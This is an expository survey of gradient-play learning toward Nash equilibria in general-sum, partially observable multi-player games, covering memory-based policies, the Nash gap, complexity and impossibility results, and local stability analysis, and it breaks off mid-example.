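# Finding Nash Equilibria by Gradient Play in General-Sum, Multi-Player Games with Partial Observation

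## Players that learn by gradient steps and see only part of the game

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Players often start without good strategies and have to learn them. A natural way to learn is gradient play, in which all players repeatedly adjust their strategies at the same time, each moving a little in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the others kept their strategies fixed.

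The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Whether gradient play reaches one depends heavily on the game. General results are hardest to obtain when the situation changes as the players act, each player sees only part of it, and their interests partly agree and partly conflict, as with bidders in a series of auctions or delivery robots from rival firms sharing a street.

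### The game

The standard model for this is the partially observable stochastic game; many papers write "partially observable Markov game" for the same thing. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave an early formal definition for games of fixed length, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives one for games that go on indefinitely. The pieces are:

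- $N$ players, numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$.
- A state $s_t$, the full situation at time $t$, which the players may never see. Chance picks the opening state from a fixed distribution.
- An action $a_{i,t}$ for each player at each step. All players choose at the same moment, and $a_t$ stands for the whole list of choices.
- A transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the players take the joint action $a$ in state $s$.
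- A private observation $o_{i,t}$ for each player, a signal whose probabilities depend on the state (and, in Garrido-Merchán's version, on the joint action that led there).
- A reward $r_i(s, a)$, with a separate function for each player.

Each player wants to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$J_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_i(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r_i(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r_i(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

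where $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

The game is "general-sum" because its definition does not tie one player's rewards to another's. Several familiar models are special cases. With one player, the game is a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of a decision-maker with imperfect sensors. If all players share one reward function, it is a pure team problem. If every player sees the state, it is an ordinary stochastic game, and most of the strong theorems about gradient play are for this case.

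### Why a policy needs memory

A player that sees only signals of the state generally can't choose well from the current signal alone, as it could from the state itself. The tiger problem of Kaelbling et al. (1998) shows why with a single player. The player faces two closed doors, one hiding a treasure (reward +10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). Instead of opening a door, the player can listen, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the original, listening has a reward of −1 and the problem restarts after each opening. In the simpler version used here, listening has no penalty, there is no discounting, and the game ends when a door opens.

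Suppose the player hears one growl on the left and opens the right-hand door. It is right with probability 0.85, so the opening is worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5.$$

Now suppose the player has heard two growls, both on the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left rises to $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.97$, and opening the right-hand door is worth about $+6.7$. A player that acts only on the latest sound cannot tell whether it has heard one growl or two, because they sound the same. The best it can do in this game, even if it randomises, is to listen for ever and collect 0.

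A policy's value also depends on what the player remembers. Storing the last two sounds and opening as soon as they agree is worth about +4.8. Keeping a running count and opening when one side leads by two is worth the full +6.7. The difference comes from sequences such as right, left, left, where the last two sounds agree but the evidence favours the left by only one growl. Kaelbling et al. found that the running count with a lead of two is also the best long-run rule in the original problem. When they cut the hearing accuracy to 65%, the required lead rose to five, so a player with a worse sensor needs more memory.

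Both are finite-memory policies, which act on a bounded summary of the past. The counting rule is a finite-state controller, a machine whose internal state changes with each observation and determines the next action. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues gave each learning player such a controller in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*. They noted that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, and that some games require infinite memory to play optimally. A recurrent neural network also summarizes the past, but in a vector of numbers instead of a discrete state.

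The memory problem is harder with several players. A lone player can replace its whole history with a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. In the tiger game the belief is one number, determined by the count. Garrido-Merchán explains why this stops working with two players. To predict what happens next, a player must also predict the other's action, which depends on a history the first player has never seen. The other player has the same problem, so each needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Planning over complete histories is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of moves. With two actions and two possible observations, a deterministic plan for four moves has 15 decision points, which gives $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ plans per player. For ten moves there are $2^{1023}$.

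Nearly all practical work restricts the players to finite memory. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, proved that any equilibrium of a game in which players use only a window of recent information is an approximate equilibrium of the full game, with an error that shrinks to zero as the window grows. The proof requires old information to lose its influence on present beliefs fast enough. It also requires that what can be inferred from the public record not depend on the players' strategies, which excludes games such as poker, where a player's public moves can reveal its private knowledge. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, also use a forgetting condition to justify finite windows, but for a narrower class of games in which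 the players affect one another only through their rewards.

### The gradient play update

Write $\theta_i$ for the numbers that fix player $i$'s policy. They might be a table of action probabilities, one row for each memory state, or the weights of a neural network. At round $k$ every player applies

$$\theta_i^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_i\!\left(\theta_i^k + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta_1^k, \dots, \theta_N^k)\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

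Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i$ gives the rate at which player $i$'s return changes with each of its own parameters when the other players' parameters are fixed. $\mathrm{Proj}_i$ moves the result to the nearest permitted value, since probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2022) studies this form of the rule for games with a visible state. Versions for neural networks usually drop the projection and convert the network's raw outputs into valid probabilities instead.

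Put the players' gradients side by side and the result is the pseudo-gradient,

$$v(\theta) = \left(\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1(\theta),\; \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta),\; \dots,\; \nabla_{\theta_N} J_N(\theta)\right).$$

The "pseudo" is there because each block differentiates a different function. (Some papers use the same word for something else. In Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, it means the gradient of a smoothed version of one function.)

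Where do the gradients come from? If the transition rule, the observation probabilities and everybody's policies are known, $J_i$ is a definite function of the parameters and a computer can differentiate it exactly, either from a formula or by running the chain rule back through the simulated dynamics. This is how researchers study small games. Usually the model is unknown, or too big, and the players must estimate their gradients from sampled play. The standard estimator, which Peshkin and colleagues derived for players with a shared reward, looks like this once each player uses its own reward:

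$$\hat g_i = \sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t} \sum_{\tau \le t} \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,\tau} \mid h_{i,\tau}),$$

where $h_{i,\tau}$ is what player $i$ remembers at time $\tau$. In words: after a reward, make every action that came before it a little more likely, in proportion to the reward. The transition probabilities do not appear, and neither do the other players' policies. They affect which games get played, but they do not depend on $\theta_i$, so their derivatives are zero. That is why a player can run gradient play knowing only its own observations, actions and rewards.

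*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) is typical in replacing exact gradients with estimates from finite stretches of sampled play, which are noisy. When the policies themselves are hard to differentiate, one can perturb the parameters at random, replay the game, and check whether the return rose. If this is done one player at a time, the number of plays needed per update grows in proportion to the number of players. Martin and Sandholm perturb all players' parameters at once and estimate every gradient from the same plays, so the number needed doesn't depend on the number of players.

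Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, treat exact and estimated gradients separately. For estimated gradients, they assume that the estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance. A result proved for exact gradients is not enough by itself to determine how many sampled games a learner would need.

### Equilibrium and the Nash gap

A set of policies $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

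$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*),$$

where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for everybody else's policies. Learning rarely lands exactly on such a point, so one needs a measure of distance. The Nash gap is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_i \left[\, \sup_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) \right].$$

The Nash gap is the largest gain any one player can get by changing only its own policy. It is zero at an equilibrium, and a set of policies with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Yang and Doan (2026) use this definition in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*. Martin and Sandholm instead add up all the players' possible gains and call the sum exploitability, so with ten players it can be up to ten times as large as the Nash gap for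 the same policies.

An example from Garrido-Merchán illustrates the Nash gap. Two rescuers face two doors, left and right, and a trapped victim is equally likely to be behind either. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, and they choose doors without communicating. They jointly score 10 if both pick the victim's door and −10 if both pick the empty one, and they lose points if they split up. If both ignore their signals and always go left, they score 0 on average. When the penalty for splitting is 2, either rescuer can raise the average score to 2 by following its signal while the other keeps going left, so this pair of policies has a Nash gap of 2. When the penalty is 20, the same switch lowers the score to −7, and the gap is zero.

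With that larger penalty, though, "both follow your signal" is also an equilibrium, scoring −0.4, because neither rescuer can improve the score by changing strategy alone. A zero gap means only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so the outcome can still be bad even when the players want exactly the same thing.

The gap also depends on which deviations are allowed. In the tiger example, always listening is the best memoryless policy, so its gap is zero if deviations must also be memoryless. If the player can deviate to a policy that counts growls, the gap is at least 6.7. Yang and Doan, for instance, look for an equilibrium among finite-state controllers, and a player might still gain by using a policy outside that class. Papers that report a gap should state what the deviating player could remember.

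Measuring the gap can also be hard, because it requires finding player $i$'s best deviation while the others' policies stay fixed, which is a single-player problem with hidden information. Researchers often train a new player against the fixed ones and report how much it gains. If training doesn't find the best deviation, the measured gap is too small.

### Stationary points, local equilibria and the real thing

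Gradient play uses only gradients, so it can identify only stationary points, which are sets of policies where no player's own gradient gives a direction of improvement within the permitted range. At the edge of that range, the gradient may be non-zero and point outwards. Every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point, but a stationary point may not be a Nash equilibrium, and partial observation is one reason.

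Consider a single player that moves twice, choosing A or B each time. It cannot tell its second turn from its first and does not remember what it did. Two As pay 5, two Bs pay 10, and one of each pays nothing. If the player picks A with probability $p$, its return is

$$J(p) = 5p^2 + 10(1-p)^2,$$

with slope $30p - 20$. At $p = 2/3$ the slope is zero, so this is a stationary point, and it is the worst policy available, worth about 3.3. At $p = 1$ the player always picks A and earns 5; any small change makes things worse, which makes this a local equilibrium. But switching entirely to B would earn 10, so its Nash gap is 5. Only $p = 0$ is a Nash equilibrium. Gradient ascent from any start above $2/3$ ends at the local equilibrium and stays there.

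If the player can see what has happened in the game, it has separate probabilities for its first turn, for its second turn after an A, and for its second turn after a B. The trap then disappears, provided training sometimes reaches the second turn after a B. The player learns to pick B there, which makes B the better opening move. Zhang and colleagues proved the general version for any number of players. If every player sees the state, the policies are tables of probabilities, and play reaches every state with positive probability, then the stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria. This guarantee no longer holds when players cannot see the state. Peshkin and colleagues showed this for players with shared rewards, where some stationary points of gradient learning are not equilibria.

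Several players add a stranger possibility. Let player 1 control a number $x$, player 2 a number $y$, with

$$J_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy, \qquad J_2 = -\tfrac{3}{2}y^2 - 2xy.$$

At $(0,0)$ both gradients are zero, but the point is not an equilibrium, because with $y = 0$ player 1's return is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, which any change in $x$ would increase. Gradient play with small steps still converges to $(0,0)$ from every starting point, because whenever $x$ rises player 2 lowers $y$, and that pushes $x$ back down. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that such attracting non-equilibria exist in both general-sum and zero-sum games. A training run that has converged has therefore not necessarily found an equilibrium, even a local one.

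### Why intuition from single-player learning fails

A single learner climbs a fixed hill. If its steps are small enough, each one raises its return, and a rising curve means progress. In a game the hill moves. To first order, one round of gradient play changes player $i$'s return by

$$\Delta J_i \approx \eta\, \lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_{j \ne i} \nabla_{\theta_j} J_i \cdot \nabla_{\theta_j} J_j.$$

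The first term is the effect of the player's own gradient ascent and is never negative. The sum is the effect on player $i$ of the other players' gradient ascent, and it can have either sign and any size. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about the common practice of running a single-player algorithm separately for each player. Treating the game as a single-player problem is exact while the other players stay fixed, but that assumption is false whenever they are learning too.

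In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest case, two players each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a higher return whatever the other player does, so both players' gradients always point towards defection. If they start near full cooperation, gradient ascent takes them to the game's only Nash equilibrium, and both returns fall from about 3 to 1. Let $p$ and $q$ be the players' probabilities of cooperating. The function $\Phi = -p - q - pq$ has the players' own gradients as its partial derivatives, so it rises even as both returns fall. A game with such a common function is called a potential game. The function need not be any player's return, but gradient play with small steps always increases it and so cannot cycle.

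Most general-sum games have no such function. A common function for two players with one parameter each requires $\partial^2 J_1/\partial x \partial y = \partial^2 J_2/\partial x \partial y$. In the prisoner's dilemma both sides equal −1. Take instead $J_1 = xy$ and $J_2 = -xy$, where they are +1 and −1. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, and the pseudo-gradient is $(y, -x)$, an arrow that always points at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps the players circle it for ever. With steps of size $\eta$, every round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + \eta^2$, so they spiral slowly outwards. (This example is zero-sum, but it is the opposite signs of the cross-derivatives that produce the circling, and general-sum games can have them too.)

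### Origins

Early theory covered games in which these problems don't arise. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, showed that if the payoffs satisfy a suitable strict form of concavity, the equilibrium is unique and players who adjust their strategies continuously reach it from any starting point. Returns in games with hidden state are rarely concave in the policy, and those in the two-turn example above are not. Computer scientists took up gradient learning in matrix games around 2000. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (work from 2000, posted online in 2013), proved that with two players and two actions each, the strategies may cycle without converging, but the players' average payoffs approach those of some Nash equilibrium. Also in 2000, Peshkin and colleagues applied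 gradient learning to games with hidden state in which a team shares one reward. They tested it on a small simulated soccer field where each player could see only the neighbouring squares and who had the ball.

Training players this way raises three questions. Do the policies converge, or do they cycle or drift? If training stops before they converge, how large is the Nash gap of the final policies? When there are several equilibria, as in the rescuers' game with the large penalty, which one do the players reach, and what determines it?

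## Proofs of what no learning rule can guarantee

The general theorems about convergence are mostly negative. They show that no learning rule of a certain kind, including gradient play, reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Nearly all of these theorems concern one-shot games, in which each player chooses once from a finite list of actions. A policy in such a game is a list of action probabilities, called a mixed strategy. A one-shot game is a partially observable stochastic game with a single state and $\gamma = 0$, so a rule that fails in some one-shot game can't work for all partially observable stochastic games.

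### Equilibria that exist but are hard to compute

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof gives no quick way to find one, and there is good reason to think no quick way exists.

The problems in a class called PPAD can be pictured as searches on a huge map of one-way streets, where each junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. Given a junction where a path begins, the task is to find a junction where a path ends, and one must exist. A short program lists the neighbours of any junction, but with $2^n$ junctions, following the path may take exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and Chen and Deng soon showed that this holds even with two players. An algorithm that found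 equilibria in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of the game's size) would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, a result written P = PPAD. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ PPAD, but nobody has proved it. The problem is still this hard if the players only need a Nash gap below a bound that shrinks like one over a polynomial in the size of the game.

One round of gradient play in a two-player one-shot game takes a couple of matrix multiplications. So if P ≠ PPAD, there are games in which gradient play needs more than polynomially many rounds to get that close to an equilibrium, or never gets that close. The same is true of every other learning rule whose steps take polynomial time to compute.

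Games with a changing state can be hard to solve even if every player sees the state. Suppose the players take turns, so that only one of them acts in each state. If the game has a known last step, an equilibrium is easy to find by working backwards from that step, one choice at a time. If the game goes on forever and each player must use the same rule at every time step (a stationary policy), there is no last step to start from, and the best choice in one state depends on the choices in other states, which depend in turn on it. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary equilibrium of such a turn-taking game is PPAD-hard, even with only two players, a constant discount factor and a constant permitted error.

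Requiring stationary policies makes this hard. If policies can depend on the time step, one can cut the game off once discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible, then solve it by backward induction. But gradient play searches among stationary policies when it adjusts a fixed table of probabilities or a network that doesn't take the time step as input.

### What hidden state adds

Hidden state makes the problem much harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies two players who share one reward, see different signals and cannot otherwise communicate. It proves that deciding whether some pair of policies reaches a given expected reward within a given number of steps is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which just checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. This holds even if the two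 players' signals together reveal the state exactly.

A tiling puzzle illustrates the proof. A floor has $2^n \times 2^n$ squares, and rules specify which of a few tile patterns may lie side by side. Each of two players receives the coordinates of a random square, bit by bit, and names a tile. The players lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or clashing tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of a perfect score only if both follow a single legal tiling of the whole floor. The description of the game grows only polynomially with $n$, but a perfect policy has to encode $2^{2n}$ tiles.

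This hardness, unlike that of PPAD problems, doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, because NEXP is provably larger than P. But it applies to finding the best joint policy, and a team game can have worse equilibria that are easier to find, such as the one in which both rescuers ignore their signals.

Even recognising an equilibrium is hard when players can't see the full state. In a one-shot game, a player can check whether it could do better by comparing the payoffs of its actions. With hidden state, it has to search for its best deviation, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that single-player problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains both NP and PPAD. Limiting the player's memory doesn't make the check easy. Vlassis, Littman and Barber proved in 2012 that it is NP-hard to find the best policy for a single player that ignores its observations and picks its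 actions with fixed probabilities. The two-turn game with actions A and B is a small case of that problem, and gradient ascent can get stuck in it.

### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Hardness results limit how fast a rule can work. They leave open whether a simple rule might get there eventually, and this is what Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled out for a large family of rules. They call a rule uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy does not depend on the other players' payoff functions:

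$$\dot x_i = F_i(x_1, \dots, x_N;\, u_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is player $i$'s mixed strategy, $\dot x_i$ its rate of change and $u_i$ the player's payoff function. The player may see the others' current strategies exactly, but not their payoff functions. Gradient play fits the definition because each player follows only the gradient of its own return.

A three-player game illustrates Hart and Mas-Colell's short proof. Each player chooses A or B. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. A player whose choice matches earns 0. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses A. The only equilibrium is $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = \tfrac12$.

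Suppose player 3 instead earns $a$ rather than 1 for choosing A when player 1 chooses B. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must choose A with probability $y = a/(1+a)$, so the only equilibrium moves to $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A rule that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 the same way in both games. Player 1 must therefore also be at rest at $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in the original game, for every $y$ near $\tfrac12$. This means that, at the original equilibrium, the derivative of player 1's motion with respect to its own position is zero. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. The matrix of derivatives that governs small deviations then has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. A smooth rule can pull the players steadily back to equilibrium only if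 all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

Under gradient play, the equations are $\dot x_1 = 1 - 2x_2$, $\dot x_2 = 1 - 2x_3$ and $\dot x_3 = 1 - 2x_1$, with eigenvalues $-2$ and $1 \pm i\sqrt3$. Unless the three players start with identical probabilities, they spiral away from the equilibrium, and smaller steps or more training will not help.

The theorem needs a family of games that includes every small variation of the example. Uncoupled rules do converge in some narrower families, such as two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by eliminating dominated actions. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to such a family already tells a player something about the others' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows their opponent's.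 Randomness and memory can also get around the theorem. A follow-up by Hart and Mas-Colell, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can find a pure equilibrium (one without randomising) with probability one in any game that has one. However, these players search for an equilibrium rather than follow a gradient.

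### Rules with extra memory

The 2003 proof assumes that a player's current strategy is the only thing its rule keeps track of. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, let each player keep some private variables as well, building on earlier work that used the same device to reach equilibrium in the three-player game. In a simple version, player $i$ follows not its gradient $g_i$ but a forecast of it:

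$$\dot x_i = g_i + \kappa\lambda\,(g_i - z_i), \qquad \dot z_i = \lambda\,(g_i - z_i).$$

The variable $z_i$ is a lagging copy of the gradient, so $\lambda(g_i - z_i)$ estimates how fast the gradient is changing. The player uses this to follow the gradient it expects at a time $\kappa$ from now. The rule is still uncoupled. In the three-player game with $\lambda = 10$ and $\kappa = \tfrac12$, play spirals inward instead of outward.

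The fix fails if every payoff in that game is multiplied or divided by four. Neither change affects anyone's preferences, but the same rule spirals outwards again. Toonsi and Shamma prove that, in games whose payoffs are sums over pairs of players, any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions is locally stable under some higher-order version of gradient play. But they also prove that, for each such version, some rescaled variant of the three-player game has a unique equilibrium that is unstable under it.

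*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extends the positive result to nearly all finite games with an equilibrium of this kind, and gives a sharper negative one. It constructs two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same fully mixed equilibrium. The players affect each other around a ring in one game and in pairs in the other. No learning rule in a very broad class is stable at the equilibrium in both games.

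For each game there is a rule that works, but I think the main difficulty is choosing its constants, which takes knowledge of the whole game, including the payoffs that an uncoupled player isn't supposed to know. The guarantee is also local, covering only players who start near the equilibrium. For some equilibria, the rule has to be rather perverse. A two-player coordination game, where both players want to match, has an equilibrium in which each chooses by tossing a coin. Players can learn it only with private variables that are unstable. In Toonsi and Shamma's example, a player using such a rule faces a constant payoff of 1 for its first action and 0 for its second, and drifts towards always playing the second.

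### A game whose equilibria form a loop

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove that in some games no rule that moves the players continuously and without randomness or memory converges to the Nash equilibria. This holds even for coupled rules, which let players know everything about the game. The result depends heavily on what "converges" means.

Their definition uses chain recurrence. A strategy profile is chain recurrent if players who start there can return to it with the help of occasional, arbitrarily small nudges. Points where a rule stands still and points on a cycle are both chain recurrent. A rule converges, in this sense, if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria. Such a rule cannot cycle or stand still outside the Nash equilibria, and it cannot leave an equilibrium for good.

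The counterexample is a two-player variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategy profiles. If a learning rule always converged to an equilibrium, the whole space would flow onto the loop. But the loop has a hole and the space has none, and a continuous flow cannot create a hole, just as a disc of dough cannot be pressed onto its own rim without tearing. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, a tool from topology that compares the shape of an attracting set with the shape of the region that flows into it.

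Equilibria form a loop only if there are exact ties among the payoffs. A two-player game is degenerate if, against some mixed strategy that uses $k$ actions, the opponent has more than $k$ best replies. Almost any small change in the payoffs removes the ties and leaves an odd number of separate equilibria. The topological obstacle then disappears, and Milionis and colleagues also give a rule that converges in nondegenerate games. The rule moves the players straight toward one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to how much they could gain by deviating, so they stop at any other equilibrium on the way.

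Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, observe in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a rule that heads straight for one fixed equilibrium reaches it from every starting point in every game, including the loop game. The earlier paper's abstract is therefore also too strong when it says the impossibility result means that some starting points do not end up at an equilibrium. In the loop game, such a rule cannot treat all the equilibria on the loop alike.

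The version for approximate equilibria needs similar care. Milionis and colleagues show that for a set of games with positive measure, no rule converges to the set of profiles with a Nash gap of at most $\varepsilon$. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09, because the approximate equilibria form a thick ring whose hole closes only somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. But their definition of convergence requires every point of the ring to be chain recurrent. Most of these games are non-degenerate, so a rule that leads to exact equilibria exists for them, and the theorem is no obstacle for a player who would accept any approximate equilibrium.

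### Convergent rules that nobody can compute

A learner can't follow the rule "head straight for an equilibrium" without knowing where one is. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask for rules that are locally tractable, meaning that the players can compute each step in polynomial time. Gradient play qualifies in one-shot games, and also with small finite-state controllers and few players, because the returns then come from a linear system of manageable size. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if some locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, from every starting point, then P = PPAD.

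This does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because PPAD-hardness does not exclude a learning rule that takes exponentially many steps, each easy to compute. Biggar and colleagues give three partial results.

- For rules that head straight for one equilibrium, the conjecture is true. They prove that one can check quickly whether a given line contains an equilibrium. One step of the rule gives the line, so computing a step is as good as finding the equilibrium.
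- A more elaborate family of rules divides the strategy space into slabs, gives each slab an equilibrium of its own and blends the directions at the borders. From a random point, such a rule almost surely points straight at an equilibrium if the game has only one, and almost surely doesn't if it has several. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard, so cheap steps would mean that fast randomised algorithms solve every problem in NP.
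- Suppose a convergent rule came with an easily computed score that improved at every step. Finding equilibria would then be a kind of local search, and PPAD would shrink to a smaller class called CLS. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues showed in 2021 that finding the points where gradient ascent on a single function comes to rest is as hard as anything in CLS. So Nash equilibria in general would be no harder to find than those resting points, which few researchers believe.

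The result about scores matters most for gradient play, since the usual way to prove that a learning rule converges is to find a score of this kind. In a potential game, the common function is such a score. The theorem makes it very unlikely that any score will prove convergence in all games. However, it only covers rules that land exactly on an equilibrium after finitely many steps, and most learning rules only approach one.

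Biggar and colleagues also explain why the full conjecture may be hard to prove. The natural strategy is to treat the hypothetical rule as a black box, ask it for steps at chosen points, and work out an equilibrium from the answers. They show that, unless P = PPAD, an adversary can always defeat this strategy. The adversary answers with tiny steps of a standard rule, which the questioner could have computed alone, and afterwards produces a convergent rule that agrees with all the answers. A proof would therefore have to use details of how the rule computes its steps. No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

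### Rough equilibria and typical games

These are all worst-case results. Each can be proved by exhibiting a single difficult game, or a small neighbourhood of one, and a designer working on a particular game may never encounter anything similar.

Practitioners also rarely need a tiny Nash gap. Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a very rough equilibrium in any two-player one-shot game, with a gap of about one third of the payoff range, and one of the papers cited in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) goes below a third. For small constant gaps, the best-known evidence of hardness was a 2016 theorem by Aviad Rubinstein. It assumes a version of the exponential time hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that some standard logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI posted a manuscript titled *The Exponential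 Time Hypothesis Is False*, so lower bounds that assume the hypothesis need re-examining. P ≠ PPAD could be true whether or not the hypothesis is.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) has the most encouraging result for typical games. It considers all games in which players rank outcomes without ties and at least one pure equilibrium exists. In all but a tiny fraction of these games, play can move from any combination of actions that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium through a chain of best replies by one player at a time. The exceptional fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of players. When such chains exist, a very simple uncoupled rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one. Under this rule, each player in each period either switches to its best reply or, with some fixed probability, does nothing.

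The result requires many players relative to the number of actions. If the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the share of well-connected games stays strictly below one. Johnston and colleagues do not bound how long learning takes, and their rule jumps between pure actions instead of following a gradient, so the result does not directly apply to gradient play or mixed equilibria. They also find that potential games make up a vanishing share of the same collection. However, the games people build are not drawn at random from all possible games, and quite a few have a potential function by design.

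## Proofs about learning that starts near an equilibrium

No simple rule reaches equilibrium in every game, but we can ask for a more modest guarantee, that gradient play converges to an equilibrium when the players start close to it. Whether it does depends mostly on how the payoffs curve around that equilibrium, and in small games one can work this out by hand.

### Reading stability from eigenvalues

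Most papers on this question give each player a cost $f_i$ to minimise, which is its return with the sign flipped. Let $x$ list all the players' parameters, and let $g(x)$ be the pseudo-gradient of these costs. With a common step size $\eta$, and away from the edges of the permitted range, gradient play is

$$x^{k+1} = x^k - \eta\, g(x^k).$$

At an equilibrium $x^*$ in the interior of the permitted range, $g(x^*) = 0$. Close to $x^*$ the function $g$ is almost linear, so a small displacement $\delta = x - x^*$ changes by

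$$\delta^{k+1} \approx (I - \eta J)\,\delta^k,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $x^*$. Its diagonal blocks contain each player's own curvature, meaning how its slope changes when it moves itself. The other blocks contain the effect of one player's move on another player's slope.

Along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each round multiplies the displacement by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The players return to equilibrium if $|1 - \eta\lambda| < 1$ for every eigenvalue. Writing $\lambda = \alpha + \beta i$, this means

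$$\eta < \frac{2\alpha}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}.$$

If every eigenvalue has a positive real part, small enough steps satisfy the condition and the equilibrium is stable, but if some eigenvalue has a negative real part, no step size satisfies it. When players maximise returns, as in the three-player game above, the signs are reversed. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) states the step-size limit in this form for any number of players.

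### Two games worked by hand

In the same-sign game, player 1 controls a number $x$, player 2 a number $y$, and their costs are

$$f_1 = \tfrac12 x^2 + bxy, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12 y^2 + bxy.$$

The gradients are $x + by$ and $y + bx$. Both are zero only at $(0,0)$, unless $b$ is 1 or −1. This is a Nash equilibrium, because when one player chooses 0 the other's cost is half its own action squared, which is smallest at 0. The derivative matrix is

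$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & b \\ b & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1+b$ and $1-b$. For $b = 1.5$ they are 2.5 and −0.5.

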